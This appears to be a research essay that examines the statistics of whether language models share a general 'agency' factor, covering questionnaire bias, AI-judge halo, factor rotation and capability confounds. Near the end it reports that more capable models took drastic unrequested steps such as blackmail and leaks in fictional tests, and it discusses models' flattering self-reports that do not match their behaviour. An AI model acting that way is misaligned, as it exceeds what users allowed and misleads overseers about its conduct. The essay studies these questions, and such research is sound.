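The same model of an answer shows how response bias can create a general factor. Once a researcher has reversed the scores on reverse-keyed items, a respondent's average score is *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*, where *p* is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. Suppose that a questionnaire measures five unrelated traits, that each model has the same bias on all five, and that bias makes up 84% of the variance, as it did for neuroticism:

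| Proportion of reverse-keyed items | Correlation between unrelated traits | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 87% |
| 3 in 10 | 0.46 | 57% |
| Half | 0 | 20% |

Even a questionnaire with three reverse-keyed items out of ten would produce a larger first component than Musek found in people. The assumption of equal bias is a simplification, though not an unreasonable one, since Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire and less so between questionnaires and tasks. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* reports a dominant dimension among models that answered many questionnaires. Such a dimension is hard to interpret unless the analysis separates out this bias.

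### Social desirability survives reverse keying

A calm person disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", and so does a respondent who gives whichever answer sounds better. In the equation for an answer, social desirability therefore changes *θ*ᵢ rather than *b*ᵢ, and adding reverse-keyed items will not separate it from the trait. Meyer and colleagues note that desirability would appear as trait variance, so the 10% to 19% of between-model variation that their method assigns to traits may include some effect of social desirability.

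Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, had already shown how large the effect could be. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches and varied the number of questions in each prompt. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
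|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations, probably because a longer list of questions is easier to recognise as a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test changed its scores about as much as showing it five questions at once.

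Pooling GPT-4's answers to short and long prompts would produce a strong general factor, because all five trait scores rise and fall together (with neuroticism reversed). That factor would come entirely from the number of questions in the prompt. This variation is within one model, not between models.

Salecha and colleagues also tried a version with only forward items, where the shift was 1.15 standard deviations, and one with only reverse-keyed items, where it was 0.54. Social desirability should have the same effect in both, while a growing tendency to agree should increase the shift on forward items and reduce it on reverse-keyed ones. The average, about 0.85, is therefore a rough estimate of the part due to desirability. It is rough because the reverse-keyed items used negations, which models may have answered less well.

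The models in that study are now old, but its design still matters for interpreting newer results. GPT-4's answers were least flattering when each item had its own conversation, and Meyer and colleagues used that condition for their main analysis. Answers to longer questionnaires may therefore show more social desirability bias than the 2026 figures suggest.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

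Neutral rewording reduces desirability in human questionnaires. Another remedy keeps the flattering items but pairs those that are equally flattering, so a respondent can't look better by choosing one over the other. In the halo formula, each rating contains a term *t*ᵢ*a* for the item's tone and the rater's attitude. When two items have the same tone, this term cancels from the difference between the two ratings.

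In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a questionnaire from 30 pairs of Big Five statements. The statements in each pair are about different traits but are similarly desirable, and respondents mark on a seven-point scale which one describes them better. To match the statements, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate their desirability from 1 to 9 and checked the ratings against human norms. Desirability differed by at most 0.18 points within a pair.

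If researchers scored these answers by counting how often respondents chose each trait, the scores would always add up to the same total, and five traits with equal variances would correlate at −0.25 on average. That arithmetic alone would rule out a general factor. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that estimates a respondent's level on each trait from the pattern of choices.

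Okada and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. The models answered the same 60 statements in matched pairs and as ordinary ratings, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. For each model and trait, the researchers divided the average shift in score between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the shifts, which gave 45 effects for each format. All 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction with ordinary ratings, but only four were significant with matched pairs.

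Profiles estimated from the pairs usually matched the personas' true profiles less closely than profiles estimated from ordinary ratings did, although most correlations stayed above 0.50. This may be partly because the pairs gave only 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment also differs from normal use, since a model that resists an explicit instruction to look good might still give flattering answers without one.

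The experiment tests distortion and can't show whether a general factor is real. Okada and colleagues drew their personas from the trait correlations in the 2010 meta-analysis that supports a general factor of personality, so the personas already had a weak general factor. Matched pairs would also tend to hide a real general factor, because a respondent who is high on every desirable trait has little reason to prefer either statement in a pair, and someone who is low on every trait has none. Neutral wording creates the same difficulty for the social-effectiveness view in people.

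Agency should be easier to study with this method than general goodness, because both ends of the scale can sound good. "I settle small details myself" and "I confirm details before acting" could be equally flattering, and a researcher could pair each with a similarly flattering statement about another trait without removing the difference in agency between them.

### A questionnaire written for language models

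Some items borrowed from human questionnaires make little sense for a language model, such as "I like to go to parties". Poor results might reflect these questions rather than the models' ability to describe themselves. Contreras (2026) removed this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The items covered 12 seed dimensions, and each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

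Factor analysis of the 240 rating items gave five factors, which together retained 100 items:

- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference is staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness is caution and a readiness to refuse ambiguous requests.
- Boldness is originality, confidence and a willingness to express opinions.
- Verbosity is adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

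Contreras found the same factors after splitting the runs in half, and mostly found them again after leaving out each developer's models in turn. Responsiveness drew items from 11 of the 12 seed dimensions. Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor, which makes it the closest counterpart to the evaluative factor in human questionnaires. Deference formed a separate factor and had a correlation of only 0.19 with responsiveness.

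The other correlations between factors were also modest. The strongest were 0.38 between deference and verbosity and −0.35 between responsiveness and boldness. If boldness is reversed, all ten correlations become positive, and the first component of the five factors accounts for about 34% of their variance. That is similar to the roughly 30% left in human personality data after researchers separate traits from rater effects. So there is a weak general dimension, with boldness at one end and the other four factors at the other. It looks a little like an agency axis, but guardedness hardly belongs to it (none of its correlations exceeds 0.09), and responsiveness is on the same side as deference.

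The scoring makes even this uncertain. Contreras reverse-worded about half of the rating items, but the items kept in each factor are all scored in the same direction. Disagreement raises the scores for responsiveness and deference, and agreement raises those for guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A model therefore scores higher on responsiveness if it disagrees with both "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated" and "I exercise my own judgment about what a user needs". A model that tended to disagree with everything would score high on responsiveness and deference and low on the other three.

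The scores show signs of response bias. Their three strongest correlations are 0.43 between responsiveness and deference, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −0.64 between deference and guardedness, all in the direction that response bias would produce. In the factor analysis, by contrast, deference and guardedness correlated at 0.09. Contreras accepts that a tendency to agree may have inflated the consistency of the scales.

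Another problem is that low scores on the deference scale may only show that the models agreed they are good at their job. All 25 models scored below 2 out of 5, from which Contreras concludes that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. However, a model gets a low score by agreeing with statements such as "I acknowledge errors directly", and many of the other statements are just as flattering.

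### Self-reports compared with behaviour

Contreras then checked the self-reports against what the models did. Each model answered 20 everyday requests five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as AI judges and rated the responses on the five factors, each skipping those from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses. The correlations across the 25 models were:

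| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Self-reports barely matched human ratings, with a mean correlation of 0.09. Unreliable human ratings can explain only part of this, because a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because people rated it most consistently and agreed best with the judges about it. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while human raters put it almost two standard deviations above the average.

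Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction for measurement error, but self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Besides the ratings, the questionnaire included 60 scenarios in which models chose one of four courses of action. Scores from the ratings and the scenarios correlated at −0.07 on average for the same seed dimension. The two formats therefore didn't meet Campbell and Fiske's requirement that two measures of one trait agree before a researcher interprets correlations between traits.

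Contreras suggests that training shapes how a model describes itself without making the description match its behaviour. This fits the steering experiments in which some directions changed a model's self-description but not its choices. But the evidence about deference is weaker than the rest. The 95% confidence interval for its correlation with human ratings runs from −0.54 to 0.23, and the requests were ordinary chat messages, so the models could not choose between asking a question and using a tool.

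### AI judges as a shared source of halo

On responsiveness, self-reports matched the AI judges' ratings much better than they matched human ratings (0.53 against 0.18), although the judges and people rated the same models and agreed fairly well. This may be because the judges and the models they rate learned a similar idea of what a good assistant sounds like. A model that describes itself in those terms and writes in that style would then get higher ratings from the AI judges than from people.

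The difference is significant on its own (p = 0.042) but would not be after correcting for testing five factors. Contreras also checked whether a single underlying quality could explain all three measures. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established", which seems right.

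Judges share at least one bias. Their ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. For responsiveness, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so length doesn't explain that result.

In tests for a general factor, adding a second rater removes only the halo that the two raters don't share. Two language models trained on similar text and feedback may share biases. If both give higher ratings to responses with a confident tone, one model's ratings of decisiveness will correlate with the other's ratings of persistence, and in a multitrait-multimethod matrix this correlation will look like a real link between the traits.

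Adding more judges doesn't solve this either. Suppose that 40% of the variance in each judge's ratings comes from real behaviour, 30% from a standard that all the judges share and 30% from the judge's own errors. Two judges will correlate at 0.70, which looks reassuring. Averaging three judges' ratings reduces their individual errors but not the effect of the shared standard. Real behaviour then accounts for only half of the variance in the average, and adding more judges can't raise that share above 57%.

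Yap suggested using an AI judge to score agentic runs. Anyone who does so should therefore first check the judge against human raters, particularly on deference, where the AI judges agreed least with one another and with people. Otherwise, a general factor in a single judge's scores could be another halo effect.

### Many personas played by one model

Some factor analyses of questionnaire answers use only one model, which requires giving it different personas. Sühr and colleagues found that without personas, most items had no variation in the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even at higher sampling temperatures, so there was nothing to analyse. With 100 personas per model, the answers varied, but none of the three models' answers formed the five separate traits found in people. Cronbach's alpha was still 0.70 or higher, so this is another case where answers appeared reliable but lacked the expected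 structure.

In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025), GPT-4 wrote biographies for 310 simulated people with a realistic range of occupations, then rated each of them, in character, on 1,710 adjectives. The most consistent solution had ten factors, including dishonesty, disagreeableness and introversion. The largest factor explained only 4% of the variance, and all ten together explained 22.5%.

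These small percentages don't rule out a general factor. Mercer and colleagues rotated the factors, a standard step that makes them easier to interpret by spreading the variance among them, so the 4% is not comparable to the share of variance explained by a first principal component. They also standardised the ratings within each persona, which removes any overall tendency to agree. An evaluative factor could remain after standardisation, because ratings of flattering and unflattering adjectives would move in opposite directions.

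The factors depended on how GPT-4 wrote the biographies. In another population, made up mostly of professionals, the biographies gave only mild faults, such as bad time management. Every persona gave the same answer to words such as "deceitful" and "treacherous", and no honesty factor appeared. When the biographies included a broader range of faults, dishonesty became the first factor in many of the solutions. Mercer and colleagues think this small change to the biographies is the most likely reason for the difference.

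Other models also played the same 310 personas on a standard questionnaire. Their answers correlated with GPT-4's adjective ratings at 0.75 on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Phi-4, almost as high as the 0.77 for GPT-4's own questionnaire answers. The correlation for Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, was only 0.22. The profiles therefore mostly reflect the biographies and an understanding of trait words that capable models share. They show very little about how GPT-4 differs from Claude.

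A researcher could obtain an agency factor in this way by writing some biographies of timid people who always ask permission and others of reckless people who never do. The personas' answers about autonomy, persistence and risk would then correlate. This would show that the model can portray a coherent agentic character, but not that the model varies along that dimension when it works as an agent, or that models differ from one another on it.

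### Questionnaires and an agency factor in behaviour

A questionnaire can at most show an agency factor in how models describe themselves. To use it as evidence about behaviour, researchers would need to show that self-reported autonomy predicts behaviour such as how rarely an agent stops to ask. Contreras's results give little reason to expect this. For the same reason, failing to find an agency factor in self-reports would be weak evidence against one in behaviour.

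A stronger design would balance forward and reverse-keyed items within each agentic trait, match statements for desirability, and vary the order of the options. It would also record the same models doing real tasks. The most useful results would be correlations between a self-reported trait and a different trait observed in the tasks, such as self-reported persistence and observed risk-taking. Response bias and flattering self-descriptions can't easily produce these correlations, because they affect only the questionnaire answers.

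The number of models needed is a practical obstacle. Contreras estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.40 with 80% power would take about 50 models. By the same kind of calculation, a correlation of 0.20, which is more realistic for two different traits measured in two different ways, would take nearly 200. Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so 200 models would provide less information than 200 independent ones. Researchers who already have recorded runs can avoid the questionnaire's biases by analysing the behaviour itself, but they must still decide how to count it.

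## Behaviour recorded across many agents

The largest analysis of recorded agent behaviour is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, which Zhao, Gao and colleagues published in September 2026. They found six separate traits and reported no general factor. Their method would have hidden a general factor if there was one, so this result is not evidence against a single agency dimension among models.

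### From 345,667 runs to 79 features

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. They discarded runs that were incomplete, too short or produced by unsuitable models, then sampled 27,803 of the rest. The sample covers 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

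Harnesses can strongly affect behaviour. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two software-repair agents. Carrying out actions made up 29.5% of the labelled behaviour in one and 17.3% in the other, although differences in their models and the sampled problems may also have contributed to the gap.

Zhao and colleagues labelled the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. For each step of a run, the model picked out up to three short quotes and assigned each to one of ten groups from Gao and colleagues' classification, such as planning, reasoning, retrieval and executing. These labels gave 211 functional features, such as the share of planning in a run or how often reasoning follows execution. The 107 linguistic features came from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and politeness.

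A model could look wordy just because its harness asks for explanations. To remove such effects, the researchers fitted this equation to each feature *y*:

*y* = *μ* + *α*(task) + *β*(harness) + *γ*(model) + *e*,

and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects. The model term has to be in the equation, since otherwise a harness used mostly by one model would absorb that model's habits.

Three filters then reduced the 318 features to 79:

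| Filter | What a feature had to show | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | similar averages in random halves of a model's runs on one task (reliability of at least 0.7) | 179 |
| Consistency | similar differences between models from task to task (average correlation of at least 0.3) | 118 |
| Discrimination | at least 10% of its variance lying between models | 79 |

The last threshold is low. For the share of planning, 24% of the remaining variance is between models and the rest is between runs of the same model. The factor analysis used only each model's averages, so it describes how models differ but leaves out most of the variation in what any one model does.

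### The six factors

Zhao and colleagues analysed the 31 surviving functional features and the 48 linguistic ones separately. Two factors explained 43% and 35% of the variance in the functional features, and four factors explained 28%, 19%, 17% and 7% of the variance in the linguistic features.

| Factor | A model with a high score | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
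|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | says what it will do next at almost every step | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | analyses what it has just observed before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | −0.20 | −0.53 |
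| Absolutist | uses many negations and words such as "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models and GPT-5.1 the least. When the researchers left out each kind of task in turn and repeated the whole procedure, both functional factors reappeared every time with nearly the same loadings. The factors correlated only weakly with the models' self-reported Big Five scores (a mean absolute correlation of 0.11), in line with the other evidence on self-reports.

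### How rotation hides a general factor

When a factor analysis keeps two factors, the analyst can choose how to describe them. Each feature's two loadings place it like a point on a map, and the analyst can turn the map's axes without moving any point. Analysts usually turn the axes until each feature has a high loading on one factor and a low loading on the other, which makes the factors easier to name. Zhao and colleagues used varimax, a popular method that also keeps the axes at right angles, so the factors are uncorrelated by construction.

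Suppose four measures of agents form two pairs. Code runs and file changes correlate at 0.58, as do retries and turns, and every correlation between a measure in one pair and a measure in the other is 0.40. Two factors reproduce these numbers exactly:

| Measure | First factor, unrotated | Second factor, unrotated | First factor, varimax | Second factor, varimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
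| File changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Retries | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Turns | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Variance explained | 49% | 9% | 29% | 29% |

Before rotation, everything loads highly on one factor, which explains more than five times as much variance as the other. Varimax rotation produces two equal factors, which a reader would probably call "acting" and "persisting" and consider independent. The correlations of 0.40 between the pairs remain, but they now appear only as the loadings of 0.28.

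If the two pairs were unrelated, varimax would give loadings of 0.76 and 0, and each factor would again explain 29% of the variance. The percentages reported after varimax can therefore be the same with or without a general factor.

An oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, avoids this problem. Contreras used one on questionnaire answers and found modest correlations between those five factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did the same with benchmark scores and found correlations of 0.67 and 0.72 between some of the factors.

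### Undoing the rotation

Zhao and colleagues published all the functional loadings, so it is possible to turn the axes back. The calculations here are not theirs. Let *a* and *b* be a feature's loadings on the planful and deliberate factors. Over the 31 features, Σ*a*² = 13.27, Σ*b*² = 10.91 and Σ*ab* = 9.46. The most variance that any single axis can capture is

(13.27 + 10.91)/2 + √[((13.27 − 10.91)/2)² + 9.46²] = 21.6,

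which is 70% of the total of 31. The second axis captures 8%. All 31 features load on the first axis, with sizes from 0.41 to 0.96, so this set of features does have a dominant general factor. The split into 43% and 35% came from the rotation.

This general factor isn't obviously agency, though. The features about planning and reasoning load positively, while the shares of retrieval, execution and grounding (exchanging information with users, tools and other agents) load negatively. Agents that explain their thinking as they go therefore score higher than agents that mostly issue commands, but either kind could work alone or check everything with the user.

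Overlap between the features also explains much of the factor's size. If a model plans in 80% of its steps, planning will follow about 80% of its reasoning steps and about 80% of its execution steps, even if the earlier step makes no difference. Six of the 31 features are probabilities of this kind for planning, and another four are the share of planning in the whole run and in its early, middle and late thirds. Nine more are similar measures for reasoning. So 19 of the 31 features largely repeat two numbers, the overall shares of planning and reasoning, and an analysis of the features was almost bound to produce a factor for each.

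The published loadings imply that the shares of planning and reasoning correlate at 0.78 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.95, or 0.74. A real tendency to think before acting would produce this correlation, but so would differences in the amount of visible text. If a step contains only a command, the labelling model can quote little else. If the agent adds a paragraph of explanation, the labelling model can find planning and reasoning there too. The number of quotes per step loads on the general factor at about 0.76, which is consistent with an effect of text length.

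Some models also don't show their thinking. OpenAI has generally withheld the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users, and almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness. But GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored low too, so hidden reasoning can't fully explain the low scores.

### Actions and language together

Analysing actions and language separately could also hide a general factor, because no factor could include features of both kinds. The two sets are related in the published scores of 78 models, where deliberate correlates with talkative at about 0.60 and planful with responsible at about −0.49. The first correlation again suggests that the functional features partly measure how much an agent writes.

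A better re-analysis would start by removing the redundant features, so that planning counts once instead of ten times. It would then analyse actions and language together, use an oblique rotation, and test for a general factor above the resulting factors. That test would need at least three factors, since with only two the result depends on an extra assumption. The re-analysis would report omega hierarchical instead of the size of the first component. The data are public, so anyone could do this.

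### Whether the features record asking the user

None of the 79 features measures how often an agent asks the user a question. Gao and colleagues' classification has a category for asking people for clarification, but it is one of 120 detailed categories, and Zhao and colleagues built their features from the ten broad groups. Asking for clarification falls in the grounding group, along with executing code, issuing commands and sending messages to other agents.

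This is a serious problem for testing Yap's agency axis, because an agent that replaced all its questions with code runs could have the same share of grounding as before. The other traits from the steering experiment are also missing, since no feature measures risk or how long an agent keeps trying after a failure.

The grounding labels are also unreliable. A person labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's labels was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.30 over all the groups and only 0.11 for grounding. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 steps, compared with the person's 11, and reasoning in 18, compared with 8. The high reliability that the first filter requires does not prevent such errors, because a model that mislabels the same style of writing every time will produce very stable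 scores.

Better labelling is possible. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three newer models sorted 36 quotes into broad groups, and their agreement with a person ranged from kappa 0.66 to 0.79. This task was easier because the quotes were already chosen. For the detailed categories, which would be needed to count questions, kappa was only 0.27 to 0.33.

Many of the runs would be unsuitable for measuring deference even with perfect labels. Just over half of the sample comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent gets a task and a command line but has no user to consult, so the absence of questions in those runs is not evidence of how deferential the agent is.

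### Capability as a rival explanation

If someone did record questions, tool calls, retries and risky actions across many models, and all of them pointed to one factor, that factor could be capability. A capable model can often work out what the user meant, so it asks fewer questions. It formats tool calls correctly, so more of them go through. It can diagnose an error and try something else, so it persists where a weaker model gives up or loses track of the task. It can also write working code, and running code counts as risky on a measure like Yap's. Such a model would look more agentic on every measure without being any more inclined to act independently.

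Quite weak effects would be enough. If capability correlates with two measures at *a* and *b*, it contributes *ab* to the correlation between them. Five measures that each correlate at 0.55 with capability, and are otherwise unrelated, would correlate with each other at 0.30, and their first component would explain 44% of the variance. To check for this, a researcher can calculate the partial correlation between measures *x* and *y* with capability *z* held constant:

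(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)].

In this example every partial correlation is zero, and the first component falls to 20%.

Models differ in general capability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Zhu found the same pattern in current models, using a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. Across 96 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

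The newest models may be less uniform. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. But the 64% figure is based on only four models, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows no such decline.

A factor named for a specific trait can also turn out to be general capability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks meant to test understanding of the physical world. Their first component explained 55.2% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it positively. Its rank correlation with a component from a separate set of general tests was 0.952. A study of agency could use the same check by extracting the agency factor from behaviour alone and then comparing it with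 separate ability tests.

By this standard, capability explains Zhao and colleagues' functional factors poorly. Planfulness correlates with task success at 0.38, so the two share about 14% of their variance, and deliberation is almost unrelated to success. Combining these figures gives the unrotated general factor an estimated correlation of only about 0.3 with success and 0.15 with release date. These may be underestimates, because the models attempted different tasks, which makes average success a rough measure of capability. Still, visible text and overlapping features are likelier explanations than capability for the size of the general factor.

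Release date matters more for the relation between actions and language. Newer models are more planful and less "responsible", and holding release date constant weakens the correlation between these traits from −0.49 to about −0.31. Part of the correlation therefore reflects differences between generations of models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agentic work has rewarded terse, plan-driven execution over a conversational style.

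Statistical adjustment can remove real differences between models. Zhu points out that removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, since newer models differ in many ways at once. Similarly, if developers trained capability and independence together, holding capability constant would remove some real differences in independence. Capability can also make a model look less persistent, because a capable model finishes an easy task sooner and with fewer calls. This could hide an agency factor that exists.

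### Separating ability from disposition by design

It is safer to deal with capability before collecting the data. Jeong's *MTI* (2026), a system for profiling the temperament of AI agents, does this for compliance. It first checks whether a model is able to follow an instruction. Only then does it create a conflict between the instruction and the model's default behaviour, so a model that fails to comply has shown that it could have. The system has four axes:

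- Reactivity is how much a model's output changes when its surroundings change but the task does not.
- Compliance runs from guided to independent.
- Sociality is how much effort a model spontaneously puts into relationships beyond what the task requires.
- Resilience is how well it maintains its performance under stress.

Compliance is close to the proposed agency axis, and resilience partly overlaps with persistence. The system also treats neither end of an axis as the better one, which should reduce the halo problem. But Jeong chose the four axes in advance, so their number is an assumption. A strong correlation between compliance and resilience across many models would be evidence for a broader factor.

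In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) adapted questionnaire statements for four traits into situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic situation and offer two courses of action. They gave the scenarios to 25 models, let each model answer freely, and had another language model decide which action the answer supported. Ten people also chose between the two actions in every scenario.

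Capability clearly affected the results. When people strongly agreed on the right action, models with more than 120 billion parameters usually chose it, while those with fewer than 25 billion often did little better than chance. A factor analysis of all 25 models on these scenarios would probably produce a dimension that separates large models from small ones.

The scenarios on which people disagreed are more useful for studying dispositions, because neither answer is a mistake. The models remained confident on these scenarios, and even the leading models leaned in different directions. Models sometimes recommended seizing an urgent opportunity where people would first have checked the practical details, a difference that resembles acting versus asking. However, this is advice to a user, and a model that gives bold advice may still be careful with its own tools.

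Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models with people one trait at a time. Their four traits have six pairwise correlations across the 25 models. Calculating these correlations for only the divisive scenarios would remove much of the effect of capability and provide a simple test for a general factor. The test would need more than 25 models to be convincing.

### Small samples and differences in kind

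Correlations between benchmark scores can be misleading when few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One score measured how often a model correctly recognised a harmless record as harmless, and another measured how little of a harmful task it completed. Across seven models, these scores correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of caution. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

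Three of the benchmarks ranked the 18 models quite differently. The median correlation between the measures was 0.22, and a standard test for the number of factors found none. This is only weak evidence against a general disposition to act or hold back, because the benchmarks test different things (in one, the model judges records of other agents) and 18 models are too few to rule out a modest factor.

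Wang and colleagues also found that a combined score on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models completed more of the work they were given, but they also more often took drastic steps that nobody had requested. Anyone who counted both as signs of agency would find a factor, but knowledge test scores would predict it fairly well.

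Models can also differ in ways that no scale from deferring to acting can describe. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports what agents did when they had no task. Agents based on GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, such as producing documents or researching a subject. An agent based on Claude Opus turned to philosophical questions about itself in all three of its runs. The agents were equally independent in all nine runs because they had no one to defer to, so they would all have received the same agency score.

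As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of autonomy, deference, persistence and risk-taking in the recorded behaviour of many models. Such a study would need tasks that every model can complete, with a user available to answer questions and a real choice between asking and acting. It would also need separate counts for each trait. Running each model under several prompts would let researchers analyse variation between and within models from the same data.
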